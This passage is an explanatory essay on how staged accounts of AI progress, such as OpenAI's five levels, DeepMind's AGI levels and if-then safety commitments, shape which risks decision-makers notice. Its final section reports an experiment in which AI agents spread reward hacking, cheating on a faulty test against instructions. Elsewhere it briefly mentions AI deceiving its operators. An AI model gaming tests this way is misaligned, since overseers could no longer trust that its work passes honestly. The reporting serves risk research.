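# How stage narratives of AI progress shape what risks decision-makers notice

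## Staged accounts of AI progress and what they are used for

A stage narrative is an account of AI progress as a series of named steps, also called stages or levels, each more advanced than the last. One common version runs from tool to colleague to intelligence. As a tool, AI is software that a person uses for a particular job, such as a search engine or a grammar checker. As a colleague, it takes assignments and works alongside people. "Intelligence" is vaguer, but usually means a system that tackles problems by itself and does so better than people can. The wording varies by speaker, and the pattern seems to have no single author.

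Most decision-makers (the legislators, regulators, officials, company executives and boards who can act on a risk) do not study AI full time. A short series of stages gives them a way to understand a large and fast-moving subject. But if some dangers of AI don't belong to any stage, people who think in stages may fail to notice them. Whether that happens is hard to determine, partly because the various series describe quite different things.

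### The best-known series

The simplest account has three stages: narrow AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Packt's *The 3 Stages of AI Development*, a text for beginners, presents them as milestones in the technology's evolution. Narrow AI performs one specific task. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them at it.

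Two people can agree that AGI is the middle step in AI progress and still disagree by years about when it arrives, or whether it already has, because they define it differently. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine definitions of AGI and related ideas. One of them counts the chatbots of mid-2023 as AGI. OpenAI's charter reserves the word for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is stricter still, requiring AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

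OpenAI produced a series of its own in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists its five levels, from a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, meaning AI able to do a whole organization's work.

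*OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders told staff the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. By level 2, they meant a system that can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools.

These five names describe different kinds of things. Conversation is a way of using a system, problem-solving is an ability, taking actions depends on what the developer lets the system do, and an organization is a unit of economic life. This makes the series hard to apply. In *AI*, a newsletter article from September, Parekh (2026) put the industry at level 3, with levels 4 and 5 still ahead. Yet the same article reports Anthropic's figures for August, according to which the company's model Claude "leads" about 26% of its AI research and development work and "collaborates" on more than 90%. That seems to count as helping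 with invention, which is level 4. Parekh also found that the 2024 list had no name for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and drew it as an engine running beside levels 3 to 5 instead of as a sixth level.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define their scale more carefully. They rate a system on performance (how well it does compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). Above the "emerging" level, they compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people literate and fluent in English.

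| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equals an unskilled person or does slightly better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen | none yet |
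| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none yet (superintelligence) |

The right-hand column is now out of date, but the rule behind it still matters. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level but was still rated as emerging, because it did worse at most other tasks. A single overall level conceals such uneven abilities, which people in the field often call jaggedness. Morris and colleagues knew this and asked developers to publish the mixture of levels for each model.

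Their paper also has a separate scale for autonomy, which describes how people and AI divide the work. (Axios reported that neither company's levels mentioned AI acting on its own initiative, which overlooks this second scale.) At level 0 people do everything themselves. Above it come:

- AI as a tool: a person controls the task and hands over routine parts of it.
- AI as a consultant: the system does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it.
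- AI as a collaborator: person and system work as equals and settle goals and tasks together.
- AI as an expert: the system leads, and a person guides it or does some of the parts.
- AI as an agent: the system acts with full autonomy.

The autonomy levels proposed by Morris and colleagues come closest to the popular sequence of tool, colleague, intelligence. The popular sequence describes periods, in which AI *was* a tool and *is becoming* a colleague, whereas Morris and colleagues treat their levels as choices. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher autonomy levels, but nobody has to use them, much as a learner might still practise in an ordinary car after fully self-driving ones go on sale. They attach example risks to each level, and those risks depend on which level people choose as well as on what the AI can do.

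The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is more explicit that the level of autonomy is a choice, since a developer can pick among its five levels without changing the system's capabilities. The levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The "consultant" here is the human, whereas on the DeepMind scale it is the AI, so anyone who carries the term over will get the division of labour backwards.

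The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, starts from a thought experiment. Take a sector of the economy and remove all the humans. Let *H* be the share of output that disappears. Then put the humans back, remove the machines instead, and let *M* be the share that disappears this time. In farming today *H* is 100%, since tractors do not farm by themselves, while *M* is probably well over 90%. The two need not add up to 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra's milestones are the points at which:

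- *H* first falls below 100%, so that machines alone can produce something, however badly (adequacy);
- *M* first exceeds *H*, so that losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people (parity);
- *H* first falls below zero, so that output would rise if the people left, as already happens in chess (supremacy).

Cotra applies all three to AI research and to AI production (the chips, factories and power plants that AI needs), which gives six milestones. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy but would not have been shocked to learn that it had. Nobody would hand research over to machines when the machines could only just manage it, so the first milestone could pass unnoticed, however exactly it is defined.

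In November 2026, the DeepMind Institute, part of Google DeepMind, addressed how AI might progress beyond AGI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes a continuum of general intelligence with four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, shifts to new technical paradigms, better coordination among many AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. A longer report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), characterizes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. This sounds much like OpenAI's level 5, whereas the DeepMind levels set the bar at outperforming every individual. The report keeps the stage names but warns that it could be a mistake to picture one great step change when AGI arrives. It suggests that a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be a more apt picture.

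### Explaining, measuring and triggering

People put these series to three uses, and a series that does well at one may do badly at another.

One use is to explain AI progress to outsiders, which is how OpenAI's five levels began. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) described them as an effort to help people understand the company's thinking about safety and the future of AI, and reported that OpenAI planned to share them with investors. Parekh has used them ever since to explain AI to "mainstream folks". A rough picture is enough for this purpose, because the audience loses very little if a system falls between reasoner and agent.

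Measurement is more demanding, since different people applying a scale to the same system should get the same answer. The DeepMind levels aim for this but don't fully achieve it. Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark, and they hesitate to specify what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims that AGI has arrived, credits the levels with making generality and autonomy explicit, but objects that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks and that these decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticized the division of all systems into "narrow" and "general" as too coarse and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

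The remaining use of stages is to trigger a duty, so that someone must act once a system reaches a given stage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, for instance, set AI Safety Levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with protective measures for each. The policy is an example of a safety framework, which is a document a developer publishes to set thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, and an if-then commitment is the advance promise to do so. When a stage triggers a duty, it has to be settled who declares that the stage has arrived and on what evidence, questions that can stay open when the stage is only used to explain progress. The duty also gives people a stake in how those questions are settled.

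The word "AGI" shows how a stage used to explain a company's purpose can later trigger a limit on commercial rights. OpenAI's 2018 charter used the word to tell the public what the company was for. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that a year later OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The licence would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained it.

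OpenAI's five levels came next, and none of them used the word AGI. Within a day of Bloomberg's report, Goldman was asking whether level 4, level 5 or some future level 6 would count as AGI. The question was reasonable because a great deal of money depended on the answer, but it could not be answered from the levels, which OpenAI had presented as an aid to understanding.

The companies needed a firmer definition of AGI than the charter's. According to a December 2024 report in The Information that Willison cites, their 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum total profits, about $100 billion. That can be tested, but a reader of the charter would hardly have taken AGI to mean the ability to earn a set profit. In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that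 it had reached AGI. The amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and makes OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to be the end of the AGI clause, which seems right.

This was a dispute about revenue, and no safety rule depended on it. But the parties were sophisticated and well advised, and over seven years they tried using a board's judgment, a profit figure and a panel to decide when the trigger had been met, before apparently giving the trigger up. A legislator who writes a stage from a public talk into a statute would face the same difficulty, with fewer chances to renegotiate.

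### Framing, and three claims to keep apart

The suspicion that stage narratives hide risks is a suspicion about framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition in a 1993 article, *Framing*. To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Stage narratives fit this definition. They emphasize overall ability and the order of arrival, and tend to give less attention to how many copies of a system are running, who controls them and how uneven their abilities are.

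That is a fact about texts, however, and an effect on readers needs evidence of its own. Morris and colleagues supply a useful case. An AI system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before it acquires strong ethical reasoning may, they note, be a dangerous combination. Its overall level could still be low, since the level depends on most tasks and chemistry is only one of them. Someone might say three things about this danger:

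- The risk fits no stage.
- Decision-makers overlooked the risk.
- The stage account caused them to overlook it.

One can check the first claim by comparing the risk with the scale. A risk might fit nowhere on the scale because an AI system's abilities are uneven, or because the risk is accumulative, growing through many small harms or changes with no single moment of arrival. Neither reason implies that anyone missed the risk. The chemistry example appears in the paper that proposed the levels, so its authors had noticed it.

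The second claim is about people, and the evidence for it is what they wrote, funded, tested for or left out of their rules. It can be true even of risks that have a clear place in a series. Officials may neglect a danger listed at level 3 because they are short of time or because acting on it would be expensive.

Those ordinary causes make the third claim much harder to establish. Even if a risk fits no stage and a regulator missed it, the regulator might also have missed it with a different account of AI progress, or with none. Finding out requires comparing similar people who face the same risk, some of whom think about AI in stages and some of whom do not.

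## The case for stages: they show where AI stands and when to act

The main case for stages is that having only one milestone is worse. If that milestone is AGI, people argue about whether it has arrived, and officials who wait for the argument to end prepare for nothing in the meantime. Morris and colleagues had policymakers in mind when they proposed their levels. They expected several steps, rather than hiding risks, to help officials "identify and prioritize risks in the near-term" as well as the extreme ones.

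### A shared scale

Before drawing up their levels, Morris and colleagues worked out six principles that any definition of AGI should satisfy:

- Judge a system by what it can do, whatever the mechanism. It need not think as people do or be conscious.
- Count both generality and performance.
- Require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
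- Judge potential, not deployment. A system able to do a job counts even if the law keeps it out of the workplace.
- Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score.
- Describe a path to AGI, with levels along it, instead of one endpoint.

These principles let people leave some disagreements unresolved. Two researchers who disagree about machine consciousness can still agree on whether a program writes working code. Describing a path to AGI also puts rival definitions on the same scale. Morris and colleagues use their "emerging" level for the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, "competent" for several definitions based on matching people at cognitive tasks, and "exceptional" for the OpenAI charter's definition. On this reading, someone who said AGI had arrived and someone who said it was far off could both be right about the same chatbot if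 they meant different levels.

Their model was the standard levels for self-driving cars, which they credit with clarifying discussion of policy and progress. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, cites the driving levels as proof that such scales can be a basis for regulation. It borrows the Knight Institute's five user roles and calls for stricter controls as an agent's autonomy rises. So people who manage risk do use levels to decide where to put their effort, though this is little evidence that they choose well.

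### Risks attached to each level

The clearest example of assigning risks to stages is a table in which Morris and colleagues pair their levels of AI autonomy with example risks. They also estimate what an AI system must be able to do before each level of autonomy is likely to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Example uses | Capability that makes it likely | Example risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
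| 0: No AI | sketching in pencil, typing in a text editor | none | those of the status quo |
| 1: Tool | search engines, grammar checkers, translating a sign | competent narrow AI | de-skilling, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | summarizing documents, generating code, recommending entertainment | expert narrow AI or emerging AGI | over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
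| 3: Collaborator | training against a chess program, socializing with AI characters | expert narrow AI or competent AGI | treating AI as human, rapid societal change |
| 4: Expert | advancing scientific discovery | expert AGI | societal-scale ennui, mass labour displacement, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | autonomous personal assistants | exceptional AGI or superintelligence | misalignment, concentration of power |

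With no AI, people face only the risks they already live with. Using AI as a tool adds the risk of de-skilling, since someone who relies on a grammar checker gets less practice at writing. It can also disrupt the industries that used to do the work. AI used as a consultant has more influence over what people believe. People may trust its summaries too much, and a recommender system that picks most of someone's entertainment could radicalize or manipulate that person.

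People interact more socially with an AI collaborator, so they may form one-sided relationships with AI characters. Morris and colleagues also place rapid societal change at this stage. Once AI leads the work and people assist, the risks are mass unemployment, widespread listlessness and the loss of a sense that humans are special. Full autonomy brings the risk of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that people did not intend. It also brings the risk of concentrated power, presumably because whoever controls the agents no longer needs many other people's cooperation.

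Each row of the table adds to the risks in the rows above it, so an office that hands work to an agent still has to worry about over-trust. But a hospital that dislikes the risks of an AI expert can move back up the table and use the same model as a consultant.

Some of the placements are rough. Disrupted industries (level 1), rapid societal change (level 3) and mass labour displacement (level 4) look like one economic risk at three degrees of severity. But the table makes some allowance for uneven abilities, since an emerging AGI can already serve as a consultant on the few tasks it does well.

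Morris and colleagues also link risks to their capability levels. Below the expert level, most risks come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. At the expert level, job losses become likely, but the system makes fewer mistakes, so officials can also see which risks to worry about less. Many extreme risks, such as a system deceiving the operators it outperforms, belong to the top two levels.

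All this is an expectation about how officials would use the levels, and Morris and colleagues report no test of it. The case for a shared scale would be weaker if trained raters kept assigning the same system to different levels.

### Knowing what to prepare for next

Officials cannot prepare for every danger at once. A sequence of stages helps by suggesting what comes next, and it can be useful even to people who disagree about when each stage will arrive.

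Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI taking over AI research. Seventeen described a similar progression, which the interviewers summarized in three stages:

1. AI speeds up research, but people must still oversee the work.
2. AI handles parts of a project by itself while people set the direction.
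3. AI carries out whole cycles of research independently.

The first two stages are similar, differing in how much of the work AI does unsupervised. The interviewers illustrate both by quoting the same participant, who expected a fivefold gain in coding speed in one quotation and a three- to fivefold gain in the other.

The sequence becomes a forecast when someone adds a measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete about half the time. One participant from a leading AI company had a milestone of 40 hours in mind, perhaps five doublings away. The participant assumed that the time horizon would double every four months, in which case "you can put it on a calendar". At that rate, five doublings would take a model from an hour and a quarter to 40 hours in 20 months, or by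 about spring 2027.

It took about 15 months for the best models to progress to tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that they could finish such tasks by 20 November 2026, when METR updated its measurements. The comparison with earlier measurements is inexact because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Still, an official who had tentatively expected this progress by spring 2027 would have been only about half a year late.

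*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar forecast that went wrong much sooner. In January 2026 the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model was at roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. This counts in favour of measured scales, because a forecaster who had predicted only that AI would soon be "a colleague" could have kept believing it all year.

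It also suggests that much of the benefit usually credited to the stages comes from the measurement. The calendar came from a doubling rate, and calculating it didn't require three named steps. Defenders of stages can reply that the stages, unlike a doubling rate, show an official why 40 hours matters, because each stage changes what there is to prepare for. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected them to release it. If that half is right, the third stage could arrive without the public knowing, and governments would need reporting rules beforehand. Several participants wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research.

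OpenAI has published a sequence of stages with dates. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that in October 2025 the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028. It met the first date, so anyone who took the announcement seriously had almost a year's notice. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

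The interviews are weaker evidence about attention than about forecasting. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and warn that the sample was not random. The participants were researchers, so the study cannot show that an official given the three stages would prepare better. The argument for stages would be weaker if capabilities kept arriving out of order, or if officials given a sequence of stages prepared no earlier than those without one.

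### Promises made before the danger arrives

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, set out the case for them in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank. The main example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Suppose a model could advise a malicious person with no deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer promises in advance that such a model will meet two conditions:

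- It will be available only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice.
- Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, will be stored where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them.

A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development as the danger approaches.

Karnofsky thinks people can agree on this without agreeing on when the danger will come. Someone who expects it next year expects the protections next year, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to do some testing and little else. They can then debate what to do in a stated case instead of debating forecasts, which nobody can settle.

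The promise also gives testers a definite task, which is to find out whether a model is close to the danger line. Testing this directly would mean letting novices build weapons, so testers start with an easier test, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. Developers can leave a margin by acting when tests suggest that a model is near the line. Since safeguards take time to build, a company that knows which ones it will need can hire people early. Regulators can later adopt the rules that have worked.

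Such a promise should also be harder to evade than one made under the pressure of a product launch, because the company has already publicly named both the danger and the remedy. Still, Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wants outside auditors and eventually regulation. He also allows for escape clauses in case a less careful rival is close to building something more capable.

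Anthropic's experience in May 2025 is the best evidence that a threshold can produce safeguards early. Its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, if a model reached certain thresholds or if the company could not show that the model was far enough below them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these protections while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. It then released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter standard without determining whether the model required it.

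To prevent misuse, the new protections used classifiers that checked what users typed and what the model wrote in real time, and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. The misuse protections covered only help with long, multi-step work on these weapons. To prevent theft, Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Because model weights are very large files, this limit gives the company time to notice someone copying them.

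In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the thresholds with several successes. It said it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. It added that the principles behind these frameworks had helped inform laws in California and New York and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act.

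The claim about classifiers is the most convincing, since Anthropic is reporting why its own staff built them. Anthropic's influence on other companies is harder to judge because the British government was promoting similar ideas at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind had other reasons to write such policies.

There is already some evidence of evasion, which counts against this argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 revision, one justification for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since a declaration would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic had also found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many earlier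 commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky led the revision and defends it. The record so far is better evidence that early promises get safeguards built than that they bind a company once they become very hard to keep.

### Risks the defenders leave out

Defenders of stages do not claim that a scale covers every risk. Karnofsky writes that if-then commitments are "not a good fit for all risks from AI", and singles out accumulative risks, for which he thinks it may be better to watch for trouble and react. He also thinks some of the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet, but adds that safeguards such as strong security for model weights could help against them.

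Morris and colleagues also concede that the risks at each level need a more complete analysis, and that much depends on the interface, the task and the user. They warn that AI may destabilize international relations if it moves between levels faster than regulation or diplomacy can follow, a risk that comes from the speed of progress rather than from any single level.

Other risks are present at every stage. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) finds that problems in the underlying model, such as inaccuracy and unfairness, can carry through to every level of an agent's autonomy. It also lists several risks that grow with autonomy, including breaches of privacy and loss of control.

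A defender of stages can accept all these gaps and still think officials are better off with a scale than without one. The strongest evidence against that view would show that having the scale made officials overlook more of the risks outside it.

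## The case against stages: some risks belong to no stage

Defenders of stages accept that some risks fall outside any scale. Critics think the gaps are larger than this suggests and include some of the most serious dangers. To judge who is right, one first has to settle what it takes for a risk to belong to a stage. A reasonable test has three conditions:

- The risk becomes serious at that stage.
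- It does so because of the abilities that define the stage.
- People can recognise the stage before the harm happens.

An AI agent might delete a company's records while tidying its server. This risk fits level 3 of OpenAI's five levels (chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organizations). A chatbot can only talk about deleting files, so the danger comes from the power to act, and the company knows when it has granted that power. An official who heard that agents were coming could prepare for this risk in time.

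Other risks fail the test in at least five ways. A risk may arrive before its stage, come from one strong ability in a system with uneven abilities, build up gradually with no moment of arrival, arise among many systems, or depend on a step that the series of stages leaves out. People may still have noticed a risk that fails the test.

### Dangers that arrive early

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, compares eight definitions of AGI and concludes that "dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition". Its examples are cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion (OpenAI's safety framework no longer tracks persuasion). This is possible because AGI has to be good at a wide range of things, while a system that is good at only one of these three could already do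 great harm.

The review also points out that "when AGI arrives" can mean when a capable system first exists, when people use it widely, or when it measurably changes society. Labour policy can wait for evidence of measurable social change, but safety measures should be timed to the first capable system, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people have access to it.

A recent case comes close to what the review describes. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said two days later that the model marked the beginning of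 the "AGI era", so anyone who waited for the word AGI before preparing for automated hacking would have started too late.

The five levels gave no better warning. Three weeks after the announcement, Parekh still placed the industry at level 3. Astra was an agent, but many weaker agents could not do this, so the ability that defines level 3 does not explain the danger. OpenAI had, however, warned earlier that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, which is set for one specific ability rather than for a general stage of progress.

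### Uneven abilities

Stage names often borrow from human development, but AI abilities don't arrive in the order that human abilities usually do. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk by Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes models that answered about half of a set of doctoral-level questions correctly but did poorly at judging whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice. The talk also describes an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Claude did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss.

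The models in these examples are old, but people had noticed the pattern before and have kept noticing it since. Dell'Acqua and colleagues named it "jaggedness" in a 2023 field experiment with knowledge workers, in which how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. That is a problem for any scale that describes AI as a person of a certain age or profession. Toner mainly criticizes a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. A smart high schooler can count crossing lines, so a reader of the chart would naturally assume that GPT-4 could too.

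Toner gives several reasons why the unevenness may last. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, whereas it may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked. A model can read a whole code base as text, but managing grants at a university involves outdated documents and knowing whom to call. Some work also faces opponents trying to make the AI fail, and some is partly physical. Toner grants that AI's abilities might even out once it can automate its own research. Until then, the order in which abilities arrive matters a great deal because it affects who gains power and who can respond.

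*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. Meredith Ringel Morris was also first author on the earlier Google DeepMind levels paper. The method takes a model's score on each task, subtracts the human average and divides by the human standard deviation. It caps the result at three in either direction so that one extreme score cannot dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a model with the same result on every task scores zero, whether it is above or below the human average.

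The worked example of the method uses two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, for a mean score of 0.49 and an unevenness index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the human average, for a mean score of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. The newer model was both better and more even. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, but the example shows that unevenness can shrink.

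This paper describes a level of AGI as a floor of general ability with spikes rising above it, and warns that anyone who tracks only the floor could be surprised by a spike. It still defends the levels, because a system with a very low floor may lack the memory or planning to do much with one brilliant skill. An attack with a biological weapon, for example, would take both reasoning and domain knowledge. A low level is therefore weak reassurance.

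How weak depends partly on how one calculates the level. The invented scores below rate an imaginary system against skilled adults, with the DeepMind scale's cut-offs applied to each ability.

| Ability | Invented percentile | Level for that ability |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 99 | Exceptional |
| Mathematics | 95 | Expert |
| Writing reports | 80 | Competent |
| Giving legal advice | 60 | Competent |
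| Planning an event | 30 | Emerging |
| Reading diagrams | 20 | Emerging |

The system's mean score is 64, which makes it competent. Its minimum would make it emerging, and its maximum would make it exceptional. Suppose the previous version had the same scores, except for a 60 at finding software flaws. Its mean was 57.5, so it was also competent, and its minimum was the same. Judged by its mean or its minimum, the system became very good at finding software flaws without changing level. Its maximum rose from expert to exceptional, but it would have risen just as far if the system had become exceptional at chess instead. An official needs the score for finding software flaws to see the danger.

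Real scores behave in much the same way. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) combines published ratings of GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities using different rules. The ordinary average is 58%. The geometric mean, which gives low scores more weight, is 16%, and the harmonic mean, which gives them still more, is 0%. These two results are so low because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. (The geometric mean would also be zero if Fourati had not replaced that score with a tiny positive number.) In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) suggests that whether people judge AI by its best or worst performance also helps explain why they disagree about where it stands. Their choice seems to go together with their overall view of its capabilities.

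### Harm that builds up

The risks discussed so far each have a moment when some ability becomes dangerous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that a catastrophe might have no such moment. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger from superintelligence is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

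Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have been getting worse for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people who no longer trust what they read or see cannot organise a response. A healthier society might have survived the same attack. The threshold in this scenario is how much society can withstand, which a scale of AI ability does not measure.

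One objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real and calls for monitoring across many sectors, but accepts that researchers still have to test the hypothesis with simulations. Kasirzadeh also argues that separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave "dangerous blind spots where risks can accumulate unnoticed". This goes beyond the claim that some risks fit no stage, because it concerns what people notice. The paper supports it by analysing the frameworks and offers no evidence about the people who use them.

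*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to provide what workers want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits also needs its citizens' cooperation less, as is already the case in some oil-rich states.

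Attempts to repair one of these systems can weaken another. For example, a state that supports people who have lost their jobs gains economic power over them while they lose power over it. None of this requires a sudden jump in ability or an AI system that plots against anyone. Each company that replaces an employee may be making a sensible decision.

People might not notice because the usual indicators, such as economic growth and the efficiency of public services, could look good. Kulveit and colleagues propose additional indicators, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

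A defender of stages could answer that all this requires AI to outcompete people at most kinds of work, which sounds like OpenAI's level 5. That would at least roughly satisfy the first two conditions of the test. The third is harder to satisfy, because people could lose a good deal of influence before anyone announced level 5. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in human skills as soon as automation looks likely.

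Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that either scenario would unfold as described. Both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, and both show a society sliding towards disaster with little resistance, whereas real people form movements, change their minds and resist. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it would fail, so the criticism seems largely fair. It makes the scenarios less likely but doesn't place them at any particular stage. Jedlička expects AI's path to branch and sometimes reverse, which fits an ordered series of stages even less well. Jedlička also suggests that merely expecting a great threshold could disrupt society before AI reaches it.

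### Harm among many systems

Most scales rate one system at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how much this can miss. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study whether they pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that treated the test inputs as special cases. An agent that could not finish honestly was supposed to stop and explain why.

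Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams and could open a shared file that contained their teammates' code and showed whether an automated check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

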